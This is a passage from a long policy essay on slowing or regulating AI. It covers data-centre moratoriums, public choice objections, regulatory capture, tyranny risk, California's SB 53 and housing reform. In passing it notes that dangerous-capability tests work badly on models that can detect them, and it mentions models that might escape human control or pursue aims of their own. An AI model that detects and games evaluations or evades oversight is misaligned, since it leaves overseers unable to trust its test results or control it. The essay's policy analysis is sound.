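Barnett warned that companies could make a sudden jump once a ban on large training runs ended. Ordinary red tape has no end date, so it might slow companies steadily instead. But a court can strike down a vague law, and a new Congress can repeal an unpopular one. If the rules had limited releases but not research, the jump after they ended could be just as large.

Passing a law under a pretext has other problems. One critic of the bias committee expected it to make AI a partisan issue and turn safety groups into targets. The critic also thought it would make new safety organisations harder to start and let companies advertise their compliance as proof of safety. The critic accepted that large political changes need some manipulation, but thought manipulation would backfire unless people who understood the danger were in charge. Another commenter expected regulation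 to come anyway and feared that bad rules would replace good ones.

Some of the complaints in the plan are genuine. A worker who has lost a job to AI may want a slower rollout without caring about extinction, and people who fear extinction can honestly work with that person. But campaigners mislead officials if they say they want fair loan decisions while hoping for gridlock. If they are found out, officials have less reason to believe them about superintelligence.

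Companies can also comply with rules that are only a pretext for slowing AI. A model that passes every test for bias could then be sold however dangerous it is, because the committee reviewing it would have no grounds to object.

### The revolt against data centres

Nobody has tried the full proposal, but American towns and states have recently obstructed the data centres that AI runs on. In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 projects worth about $96 billion, according to figures in Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026). State legislators introduced over 200 bills on data centres that year and passed 40.

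The opposition then grew quickly. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported more than 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023, the vast majority of them from 2026. By August, Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide* put the count above 500, though such totals depend on what is included. Most of the measures are pauses while officials write rules. In July, New York began the first statewide moratorium, which stops certain environmental permits for up to a year for sites that use 50 megawatts or more, according to Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?*.

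On 3 November voters also backed tighter control. Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that they did so in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by the next day. Boise then temporarily banned new "mega data centers", although it had no applications for any.

Cities cite electricity, water, noise, land and pollution as their reasons for opposing data centres. Greenwood doesn't report any of them raising concerns about losing control of superintelligence. The opposition also crosses party lines. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) cites a July poll in which 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data centre in their community.

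### How much capacity they stopped

The best project-by-project figures come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data to the industry. It estimated in October that developers had planned about 21 gigawatts of data center capacity in areas with moratoriums, and that only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. For comparison, it expected 38 gigawatts to open in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that most moratoriums did not cover the relevant site, permit or dates.

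Many towns had banned data centers where nobody was building them. Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, although developers had plans for less than 5 megawatts there. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) reports that two thirds of new facilities are going to rural areas, while most of the bans are in metropolitan ones. Developers can also move. S&P Global quotes a warning that broad moratoriums may send projects to states with more predictable rules, but nobody seems to have a good count of how many have moved.

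Another firm, Sightline Climate, is much more pessimistic about construction. It estimates that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and equipment, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) replies that such estimates count announcements by inexperienced developers who were never going to finish on time. Even if Sightline is right, delays caused by equipment shortages aren't evidence about red tape.

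The strongest evidence for the red tape proposal comes from an Oracle campus in New Mexico that wasn't subject to any moratorium. Oracle planned to power it with on-site gas turbines and applied for permits just below the pollution level that triggers stricter rules. State officials found that the turbines at one of its two power plants could emit about twice as much as the application allowed. After some 7,000 public comments, Oracle switched to fuel cells, which needed a new gas pipeline. The state land office refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal staff objected that a historic preservation office hadn't signed off. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect 2029. Several offices with narrow duties unrelated to AI may therefore have delayed a major AI project by about two years.

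States could soon do more than towns to slow datacenter construction. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, call a long freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their forecast. An audit of grid connections began there in August, and in September the state stopped issuing certain environmental permits. In October, Oregon froze air and water permits until July 2027. Barkin et al. worry less about politicians who only set conditions, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change the cooling system and then carry on. Such conditions have the same weakness as the bias committee, since a company that deals with the stated complaint is free to build.

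### Whether safety groups took part

People who fear extinction didn't start the local revolt, and they disagree about whether to join it. Some would accept parts of a moratorium in exchange for allies against the AI companies. Others think joining wastes political capital better used to explain alignment and biological weapons to legislators. The blogger Andy Masley doubts the backlash will do much for safety by itself, though he sees it as a chance to get more people thinking seriously about AI. He argues that safety advocates shouldn't repeat the false statistics behind the backlash and says, as far as he knows, they don't.

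The two causes come closest to each other in Congress. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt to the construction of new AI data centres. Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's office, Ocasio-Cortez talked about electric bills, surveillance and deepfakes as well as existential harm. Over 200 environmental groups have also called for a national moratorium, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. This somewhat resembles the coalition that the 2022 proposal imagined, though its members seem sincere about their reasons.

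### One country or the whole field

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). That is slower than in 2023, but growth had already slowed before most of the moratoriums. At this rate, the industry makes up even a large loss fairly quickly:

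| Capacity that fails to open on time | Share of new American capacity | Time for growth to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The three delayed projects | 6% of 2027 | Under a month |
| Everything planned in Texas | Nearly 30% of 2028 | Under five months |
| Everything in states where a candidate for governor wanted a pause | About 48% of 2028 | Under nine months |

The comparison is rough because it applies a worldwide growth rate for chips to American buildings. It probably overstates the delay to AI, since companies that can't install chips in Texas can install them somewhere else. A company short of computing power can also keep its research going by serving fewer customers, so the most dangerous work might be the last to slow down.

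A national halt would have a much larger effect at first. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts over 50 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide in 2027, and the firm's other figures suggest that up to three quarters of it would be American. But companies would then look for sites abroad, since slowing construction doesn't reduce the demand for computing, as Brookings points out. Other countries have limits of their own. Denmark's grid operator, for example, has paused new large connections with roughly 14 gigawatts of data centres waiting, according to Tech Brew. The pause is meant to protect the grid, though, and the operator could lift it as soon as it had enough power.

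The effect on the most capable models would depend on how far behind foreign developers are. If they are only months behind, as Narayanan and Kapoor say of models that anyone can download, they could soon reach the level where American developers stopped. AI would then advance at the foreign developers' pace, which might be much slower because they would have fewer chips and nobody to copy, but would no longer depend on American rules.

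The FDA can slow drug development far beyond the United States because companies everywhere want to sell to Americans. An AI company, however, can train a model in one country and use it in another. To slow the whole field, a government would need to control something every developer needs, and advanced chips are the best candidate. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would restrict exports of these chips to countries without laws against AI's existential risks, which would give other governments a reason to pass such laws. Such a rule has to specify exactly which chips and countries it covers, so vague wording would weaken it.

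## Whether governments would make the risk worse

The plan for deliberate red tape assumes that officials who obstruct everything will also obstruct the dangerous work. But they might exempt the army, please the biggest companies and overload a small safety group with paperwork. Overlooking this isn't special pleading, because someone can be right that AI's potential for harm makes it an exception and still be wrong to expect a government that mishandled housing to do better with AI.

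The objection comes from public choice, the study of how officials and voters follow their own incentives. Critics of the FDA already reason this way, so they can hardly ignore the objection when they ask for an AI agency.

### What officials gain and lose

Maxwell Tabarrok argues that officials care most about harm that falls on their own voters before the next election. Most of the harm from extinction would fall on foreigners and future generations, so he expects officials to discount it, as they discount public debt and climate change. They have much stronger reasons to want AI for their armies and police. Well-organised groups such as copyright holders and drivers' unions will also press for rules that protect their incomes. He therefore expects a government that regulates AI to hold back useful products while it builds the most dangerous systems itself.

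The same incentive can explain both this and the opposite complaint about the FDA, that its officials worry too much about harm. A drug reviewer fears the hearing that follows a bad approval, but no hearing would follow human extinction. An AI agency could therefore be very strict about a chatbot that libels a senator and careless about a model that might escape human control.

Tabarrok's evidence about lobbying comes mostly from the Senate hearing where Altman asked for licensing. Amy Klobuchar asked about royalties for local news, and Marsha Blackburn about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Members of Congress have now written several bills that would let a regulator block dangerous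 models, so Tabarrok's 2024 conclusion that no government would seriously consider regulating misaligned AI is out of date. But none of these bills has become law, and the executive order of June 2026 covers only hacking ability, which is of obvious interest to the military.

His argument also depends on the danger being distant. If AI could kill everyone within ten years, officials would be at risk along with their voters and children, so self-interest would favour caution. But officials would first have to believe the warning, and one commenter on the essay thought very few people in government even understood it.

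Another commenter, cousin_it, asked why anyone would reject governments as short-sighted and then trust companies that care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that a retiring farmer won't ruin the soil in his last season, because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician near the end of a term has nothing to sell. This argument works well for farms, because the buyer can test the soil and the farmer loses most of the value he destroys. It works less well for AI companies, because their shareholders can lose no more than their shares, however large the disaster.

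David Mathers, replying to Tabarrok on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that regulating AI companies and funding military AI are separate choices, so a government could leave the companies alone and still spend heavily on military AI. He also thought that slowing the companies would slow military AI, because the companies do the basic research for commercial reasons. This is plausible while armies buy their AI from the same few companies, but less so if a government takes over the research.

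### An environmental law that obstructs clean energy

Tabarrok thinks the environmental movement of the 1970s is about the best that AI campaigners can hope for. It won laws that bound even the federal government, including the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970. NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they build it, pay for it or grant it a permit. Opponents can sue if they think an agency missed something, so agencies write very long studies.

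The United States now needs to build a lot of clean energy, and the same procedure delays it. Tabarrok says there are exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and for highways but not for high-speed rail. Compliance also hurts Shell much less than it hurts a start-up such as Terraform Industries, which wants to make natural gas from sunlight and air. The campaigners got the powers they asked for, and other groups later used those powers for their own purposes.

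He overstates the contrast a little. NEPA applies only where the federal government is involved, and most American solar and wind farms are on private land. But the history fits his account fairly well. Congress gave some oil and gas drilling an exemption in 2005, when NEPA was 35 years old, and didn't set firm deadlines for the environmental studies the law requires until 2023.

NEPA delays the wrong building projects. An AI law would do the same if it delayed universities and start-ups while the Pentagon's suppliers went ahead, so it could disappoint even people who want to slow AI.

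On the Effective Altruism Forum, tlevin replied to Tabarrok that a single bad law proves little. Tabarrok would have to show that AI rules are more likely to resemble NEPA than the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The CFC ban is particularly awkward for him because governments agreed to prevent a harm that was global and slow. However, chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, an advantage that AI regulators may lack.

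These examples also suggest that laws are more likely to go wrong when compliance is a matter of judgement. An inspector can test petrol for lead, and lobbying can't change the result. NEPA requires a study, and people can argue for years about whether the study is good enough. A limit on computing power is more like the ban on leaded petrol, while a requirement to assess a model's effects on society is more like NEPA.

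Tabarrok answered that campaigning for even a good rule can backfire, because it spreads fear of AI that other people use to support bad rules. He has a point about the senators at Altman's hearing. But as tlevin said, other people will push for bad rules anyway, and if those who worry about catastrophe stay silent, Congress will hear only from the copyright holders.

### Capture and desperate measures

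Kokotajlo found Tabarrok's essay frustrating because Tabarrok seemed to assume that campaigners didn't know how badly governments work. He wrote that they know regulation often goes wrong but think that leaving artificial general intelligence unregulated is even more likely to end in disaster.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted that they had thought about it enough. He had seen hardly any writing on how regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it is meant to regulate, might make extinction more likely. Another commenter said nearly everyone he knew in AI policy had considered the problem. Ngo replied that he meant papers, talks or blog posts, not a few minutes of brainstorming. Kokotajlo was also surprised, since he remembered raising the problem with Ngo many times and even calling capture the most likely outcome.

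Ngo also rejects the form of Kokotajlo's argument. He quotes the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who thinks that people who believe everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up. If they are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do, so their choices matter mainly if they are wrong. In that case, a desperate gamble could cause the disaster they fear.

This reasoning works only if nothing pessimists do would help much in the world where they are right. If a law could cut the chance of extinction from 90% to 60%, they would have a great deal to gain in that world. Kokotajlo made a similar point by comparing regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. Surgery often goes badly, but that isn't a reason to refuse it. The comparison is fair if the diagnosis is clear, but Ngo's complaint is partly that the pessimists are much too sure of their diagnosis.

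*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* consists of four short stories about how this could happen, the first two of them involving an imaginary agency:

- A safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager makes her spend her time on its trouble recognising faces with tattoos, because the agency won't approve it otherwise.
- A group that wants to study how models work can't get permission to use enough chips. Military contractors can, because their forms are already half filled in.
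- After a frightening film, the United States shuts its AI companies down. Researchers move abroad, and within four years AI is as advanced as before but in countries that care less about safety.
- A licensing law puts powerful open models out of reach, so everyone has to buy from three companies, which end up dictating policy to the government.

These four stories are meant as patterns, not predictions. Some can't happen together, and a critic could just as easily write four about unregulated AI. The second contains the best idea, that an agency created by a coalition with conflicting aims has procedures instead of a goal. It is a mistake to assume that an agency will do what its founders intended, and that mistake should be familiar to people who worry that an AI trained for one purpose will pursue another.

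One reader objected that aircraft makers face much the same problems, yet regulation has probably made flying safer. The author answered that people broadly agree on what a safe aircraft is but disagree about whether current AI methods will level off harmlessly or kill everyone. A law passed now might just preserve the opinions of whoever happened to win. That is a good argument against detailed safety standards, but a weaker one against rules that don't require anyone to define a safe model.

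### Rules that leave little to capture

Kokotajlo thinks the rules discussed in 2024, which combined tests with promises to fix any problems they found, were at high risk of capture. His disappointment with those rules was part of why he left OpenAI. He would be happy with a pause because it is harder to capture than anything more nuanced. Lobbyists can argue about what counts as an adequate test, but it's harder to disguise a forbidden training run as a permitted one. Still, somebody has to set the limit and decide on exemptions, and he would expect the lobbying to focus on those decisions.

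He didn't expect a pause to happen, because the companies were too powerful. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their most advanced internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project. They would also have to publish their reasons for believing that their models have the intended goals and limits, so that everyone could at least see if those reasons were poor.

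Disclosure rules seem to carry little risk. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, an essay by someone who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, reviews such rules individually and supports nearly all of them. Protecting whistleblowers could expose dangerous conduct with almost no downside. Requiring companies to publish safety policies would achieve less, since most leading companies already do, and it might encourage them to avoid commitments that could later bind them. Tests for dangerous abilities give companies a target and work badly on models that can detect them.

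The essay also considers whether mild rules lead to strict ones. Mild rules might make politicians more comfortable with regulating AI, or let them say they have already dealt with it. The essay cites a 1983 review of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a larger one. The review's results were mixed, so neither campaigners for a ban nor libertarians who fear a slippery slope can be confident that disclosure rules would lead to stricter ones.

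People who say they want narrow rules often oppose them in practice. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, describes himself as sceptical of AI regulation in general but thinks catastrophic risks need targeted laws. He is puzzled that writers who agree with him keep opposing the bills. Tabarrok could explain some of this opposition, since every real bill contains something that a lobby or an agency might misuse. But someone who rejects every bill for that reason in effect opposes all regulation.

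### Ball's narrow exception

In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), Dean Ball distrusts the state about as much as Tabarrok does but still wants some AI regulation. Ball calls himself a classical liberal with conservative instincts and says, "I oppose literally almost all AI regulation." He rejects any pause or ban, taxes meant to protect jobs, and laws on algorithmic discrimination, pricing and addiction. He doubts that AI will kill everyone. Outside AI, he would abolish entire areas of law.

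His one exception is for catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI, such as a cyberattack on hospitals and power plants. He argues that such catastrophes are very bad, that protecting people from attack is a large part of why states exist, and that companies have too little reason to prevent them. If somebody used an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage, the company, which he values at $800 billion, could not pay for most of it.

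Ball thinks the most important reason may be that the state will step in whatever libertarians say. He fears that once security officials understand what frontier models can do, they will try to keep the technology for themselves, which would give them an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and deprive everyone else of its benefits. Libertarians who deny the risks will have no influence over what happens then. Ball would rather define the state's role in advance and keep it small. He wants private institutions to stand between the government and the AI companies. He borrows Cowen's phrase "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" for an arrangement that improves safety somewhat and gives governments some control but not too much.

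Ball's position is a better answer to Tabarrok than Kokotajlo's is, because it doesn't assume a well-meaning government. Ball even cites officials' desire for control as a reason to act early. But the private institutions could also be captured, either by the companies that pay them or by the officials who license them. Ball's exception also doesn't cover the danger that worries Yudkowsky most, a model with aims of its own, though an auditor looking for hacking ability might happen to find one.

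### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments impose few burdens on AI companies now while gaining the knowledge and legal power to act competently later. Winter and Bullock assume that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that any government will eventually regulate it, and that an agency needs years to prepare.

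They would require companies to publish some information and report more sensitive details privately, then have auditors check both. They also want to protect whistleblowers who report a serious danger even when no company has broken a law, and to help companies guard their models from foreign spies. Governments would hire many more experts. These measures would burden companies little. For example, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the Trump administration dropped would have required about five companies to email officials every few months. The word "radical" refers to public spending, which they think should be almost unlimited. They think even a 5% chance that a measure will be useful justifies it.

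They also want agencies, not legislatures, to define which models a law covers. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months of the California legislature passing the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the definition quickly, but the legislature would have had to pass a new law.

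Libertarians may answer that a regulator given new powers will start finding reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock call this a legitimate concern, and Bullock (2026) says in an article for AI Frontiers that he can't promise nobody will abuse the new powers.

I think their plan only partly escapes the public-choice objection. An option that officials hold can hurt the public, even though it can't hurt the officials themselves, who can always decline to use it. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of needing some power over AI, and that having it ready would then be worth 100. If the power isn't needed, officials use it anyway with probability m and do 20 worth of damage. The power is worth 10 − 18m on average, so people are better off without it if m is above about 56%. If misuse would do only 2 worth of damage, the power is worth having even if officials are certain to misuse it.

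Reporting duties are like the second case, since an official who knows what a model can do still can't forbid it. The power to redefine which models a law covers is closer to the first case, especially if Congress later attaches strict duties to the definition. Companies would also have the most reason to lobby over this power.

Winter and Bullock rely on elected politicians to restrain the agencies, which doesn't help if the politicians are the problem. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court had ruled a week earlier that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, long an independent agency, without cause. An administration could therefore dismiss the experts that Winter and Bullock want to hire, or use them against its opponents.

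### Concentration of power

A government could also control AI competently and use it to rule permanently. This is a separate danger because it grows as officials become more competent. Howard (2023) warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing and surveillance would concentrate power in this way and could undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment.

Because of this danger, regulation could double the chance of aligning AI, from 10% to 20%, and still halve the chance of a good future, to 5%, if three quarters of the successes ended under an authoritarian state. This result assumes that aligned AI never leads to tyranny without regulation, and that life under the authoritarian state is worth no more than extinction. If aligned AI led to tyranny half the time without regulation, the unregulated path would also have a 5% chance of ending well. And if life under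 the authoritarian state is worth more than a third as much as a good future, regulation has the better expected outcome.

People disagree about that value. Rudi C, a commenter on Tabarrok's essay, would prefer extinction to a stagnant totalitarian state and suspected that people who want such controls had never lived under totalitarianism. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied that he arguably had and his parents certainly had. He thinks advanced AI itself makes totalitarianism more likely, and he supports a pause partly to give people time to prevent it.

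The chance of tyranny that someone should tolerate also depends on how dangerous they think AI is. If regulation would halve the chance of catastrophe, and tyranny is as bad as extinction and happens only under regulation, the limits are:

| Chance of catastrophe without regulation | With regulation | Regulation is worse if the chance of tyranny exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
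| 10% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Ngo says that people who put the risk of extinction at 10% and people who put it above 80% are no longer natural allies, probably because they disagree about how much risk of tyranny to accept to prevent it. If a law had a one in five chance of producing a tyranny, people in the second group would think it worth the risk, while people in the first would see it as a catastrophe.

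A dispute early in 2026 gave a concrete example of the danger. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out mass domestic surveillance and decisions to kill made by AI alone. When the company refused to drop these limits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries and that could cut Anthropic off from other contractors. The investor Marc Andreessen said that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin (2026), who has for years called for more oversight, answered that someone can let a fire chief close streets for safety and still object when he demands bribes to reopen them.

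That answers the hypocrisy charge, but a libertarian might add that people should think twice before giving more power to a government that has misused the power it has. Alexander reasons this way in *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. He suggests repealing the supply chain law, even though it is useful against companies such as Huawei, because the government has shown that it can't use the law responsibly.

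The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the same reasoning to AI safety laws in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that a would-be despot could use them against any model. A model that criticises the president's tariffs might count as manipulative, and one that refuses to help with surveillance might count as a threat to national security. He estimates that using AI to monitor all 100 million security cameras in the United States, checking one frame from each every ten seconds, would already cost about $30 billion a year. He expects the price to fall tenfold each year, which would bring it to $300 million in two years.

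But these figures also show why refusing to regulate AI wouldn't protect anyone. Patel expects models that anyone can download to be good enough for this kind of surveillance by 2028, so a government wouldn't need a company's cooperation. Nor would it need a new law to threaten a company, since the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with a 2018 law about foreign hardware and a 1950 law about wartime production. Patel admits he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a despot couldn't use. He would ban particular destructive uses of AI and pass laws to limit what the government may do with it.

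Companies could also concentrate power. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* points out that classical liberals oppose intervention because it might lead to tyranny, while many people in the AI industry believe they are building something that could govern the world. Ball replied that he doesn't expect one AI to take control and that the Industrial Revolution is the best precedent. It remade the world in ways nobody chose and turned out well, though he thinks a reasonable person at the time could have opposed it.

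The risk also depends on which rule governments choose. An official who enforces a cap on computing power has no reason to check a model's answers about tariffs, but one who must judge whether a model is manipulative has to check them. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers off their list because of this danger, and they suggest allowing governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Kokotajlo's most ambitious proposal would put all research on artificial general intelligence into a single United Nations project, where many countries could watch the work and vote on each big training run. No single government could then quietly seize the technology, but whoever gained control of the project would have no competitors left.

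## Building more while restricting AI

Some of the people who want governments to restrict AI are also trying to loosen restrictions on building apartments. Critics of regulation have recently had more success with housing rules than with drug rules, and a few of those who succeeded have also written AI laws.

### How a city prevents building

Suppose a developer wants to replace a shop near a railway station with 40 flats. The city's height limit allows only three storeys, and the parking it requires would take up most of the ground floor. If the developer asks for an exception, the planning commission holds a public hearing. Many permits are discretionary, meaning officials can refuse a building even when it meets every written rule. A neighbour who loses at the hearing can appeal to the city council, then sue, arguing that officials didn't study the environmental effects properly.

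A project can fail even if nobody is very hostile to it. If five parties can each block a project, and each approves 85% of them, only 44% go ahead. Those that do also cost more, because the developer pays interest and legal fees while waiting. New York State's decision to exempt new housing in built-up areas from state environmental review could save up to $82,000 per apartment in New York City, according to an analysis cited by Pew Charitable Trusts (2026).

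When a city adds jobs but few homes, people bid against each other for the homes it has, and rents rise. Workers who can't afford to move there stay in places where they produce less, which lowers the country's output.

Duranton and Puga (2023), in *Urban Growth and Its Aggregate Implications*, estimated how far house prices had risen above costs. In 2012 dollars, a basic 2,000-square-foot house cost about $143,000 to build, and a quarter-acre of farmland at the edge of a city cost about $2,500. In seven large metropolitan areas, including New York, Los Angeles and San Francisco, a typical new house at the edge sold for at least $200,000 more than it cost to replace. Some of that gap may be because the houses sold were better than the basic one, but construction costs vary far less between cities than the gap does.

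### Estimates of the lost output

Hsieh and Moretti (2019) published the most influential estimate in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*. They asked what would have happened if New York, San Francisco and San Jose had regulated housing only as strictly as the median American city. In their main scenario, annual growth between 1964 and 2009 would have been about 1.08% instead of 0.80%, and they reported that GDP would have ended up 3.7% higher.

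Those figures are inconsistent. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out in *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation* that 45 years of the extra growth compounds to about 14%. Hsieh and Moretti agreed that they had made a mistake, and for a while the case against zoning looked almost four times as strong.

A more serious correction reduced the estimate instead. When Greaney (2026), in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, tried to reproduce the result, he found errors in the code and calculated that the looser rules would have lowered output. The result also changed with the unit used to count people, which shouldn't matter. After he fixed that problem, output rose, but by roughly a hundredth of the published figure. Hsieh rejects this criticism.

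| Estimate | Areas with looser rules | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and Moretti, as published | 3 | 3.7% |
| The same, with Caplan's arithmetic | 3 | about 14% |
| Greaney's modified model | 3 | about 0.04% |
| Duranton and Puga | 7 | 7.95% per person |

Duranton and Puga used a separate model, so Greaney's corrections don't apply to it. They estimated what would have happened if the seven areas had issued building permits between 1980 and 2010 at the 75th-percentile rate for American cities. New York would have had 27.6 million people in 2010 instead of 20 million. Average consumption would have risen by 2.16%, much less than output, because bigger cities mean longer commutes and more congestion.

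These estimates differ so much that no single figure for national output deserves much weight. The claim about rents is easier to check, but it has critics too. In *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2026) found that measured limits on supply don't explain why prices and building differ between American cities, and suggested that looser rules might not make homes more affordable. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), they say they don't deny that supply matters, but that it seems to respond in much the same way from one city to another. Supply could respond similarly across cities even if restrictions keep prices up in all of them.

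Austin, Texas, is the reformers' favourite example. The city loosened its zoning and permit rules and added 120,000 homes between 2015 and 2024. Its median rent fell from $1,546 in 2021 to $1,296 in 2026, according to Pew Charitable Trusts, while its population grew. Rents in 2021 were unusually high after people moved there during the pandemic, so new building may not explain all of the 16% fall, but it's hard to see how rents could have fallen so far without it.

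### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

On 11 July 2026 the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act became federal law without the president's signature. The Senate had passed it 85 to 5 and the House 358 to 32, according to the National League of Cities' *What is the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act?* The act gives more federal money to expensive areas that build homes and less to those that fall behind on building, and it drops the rule that factory-built homes must keep a permanent steel chassis. In *Environmental Provisions of the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*, Mandelbaum (2026) identifies several exemptions from environmental review, including one for federal help with homes on previously developed sites, and sees a "bipartisan antipathy" to such reviews.

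The law leaves zoning to states and cities, and Congress still has to fund many of its programmes. States have gone further. In 2025 Texas passed seven housing bills, and California loosened its environmental review law and legalised mid-rise apartments near major public transport stops. In 2026 Kansas let people build duplexes and small backyard homes "by right" where zoning allows them, so officials must approve any plan that meets the written rules. Wyoming gave officials 30 days to decide on a permit for a house or duplex, and if they miss the deadline, the builder automatically has permission. The National Law Review's *State Housing Reforms Continue in 2026* (2026), an article by the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity, describes the Kansas and Wyoming laws.

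### People who work on both

Mowshowitz founded a small think tank, Balsa Research, to work on bad laws that get little attention. It has focused on the Jones Act of 1920, which lets only American-built, American-owned, American-crewed and American-flagged ships carry goods between American ports. Almost no cargo now travels by sea between those ports, and Mowshowitz complains that gas producers in Houston can't ship their gas to Boston.

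Balsa spent only about $143,000 in 2025 and paid Mowshowitz nothing, according to Balsa Research's *Keeping Up Against the Joneses* (2025). That year the government proposed restrictions similar to the Jones Act's on up to 20% of American exports by sea. Other groups were fighting a plan to charge Chinese-built ships millions of dollars in port fees, so Balsa testified against the export restrictions, which the government then almost entirely dropped. Balsa claims part of the credit. It is paying for two studies of the Jones Act's economic effects. It also wants to work on housing and environmental review, but doesn't expect to without much more money.

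Scott Wiener has done far more about housing. As a California state senator, he wrote laws to speed up apartment building, limit environmental review and force uncooperative cities to allow homes. CalMatters reports that he had wanted the 2025 law on apartments near public transport since his first year in the legislature, 2017. He also wrote SB 1047, the AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and its milder successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

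San Francisco elected Wiener to Congress in November 2026, and he will take Nancy Pelosi's seat in January. His opponent conceded (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). In his housing platform, he proposes rewriting the National Environmental Policy Act so that it doesn't obstruct "climate friendly housing". He also proposes, in his AI platform, a Federal AI Safety Administration. The agency would test models and would license laboratories to train models once the laboratories had agreed to meet federal safety standards, according to Mission Local (2026).

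Wiener isn't a libertarian, and some of his other plans would make AI more expensive for reasons unrelated to extinction. Scott Wiener's campaign (2026) proposed a fee on new data centres and a tax on companies that make huge profits from AI, giving the example of drug companies that use it to create scores of new medicines. Someone who supports deregulation because it brings cures sooner would probably dislike that tax.

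He has also overruled cities on housing while opposing a federal ban on state AI laws, which can look like siding with whichever level of government agrees with him. But in Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026), he objected that Congress wanted to block the states without passing any rules of its own. The same week, he said SB 53 would make a good national standard. When California overruled its cities, it at least replaced their rules with others.

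Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the biggest organisation to support both causes. It has funded housing campaigners for about a decade and is one of the largest funders of AI safety. In March 2025 it announced a fund of at least $120 million for "abundance and growth", which pays for work on housing, energy, scientific research and other sources of prosperity. A funder can support both causes more easily than a politician can, because its grantees don't have to agree with each other.

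### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, 100 times the level at which MIRI's treaty would ban training. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As the law firms Goodwin (2025) and Fisher Phillips describe it, these companies must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks;
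- publish transparency reports on their models;
- share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent.

The law protects employees who report dangers and includes plans for a public computing cluster for researchers. It doesn't prescribe particular tests, and it leaves out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. That maximum is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties, and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

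| | Discretionary building permit | SB 53 | Wiener's proposed AI licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission first? | The developer of the building | Nobody | A laboratory, before training |
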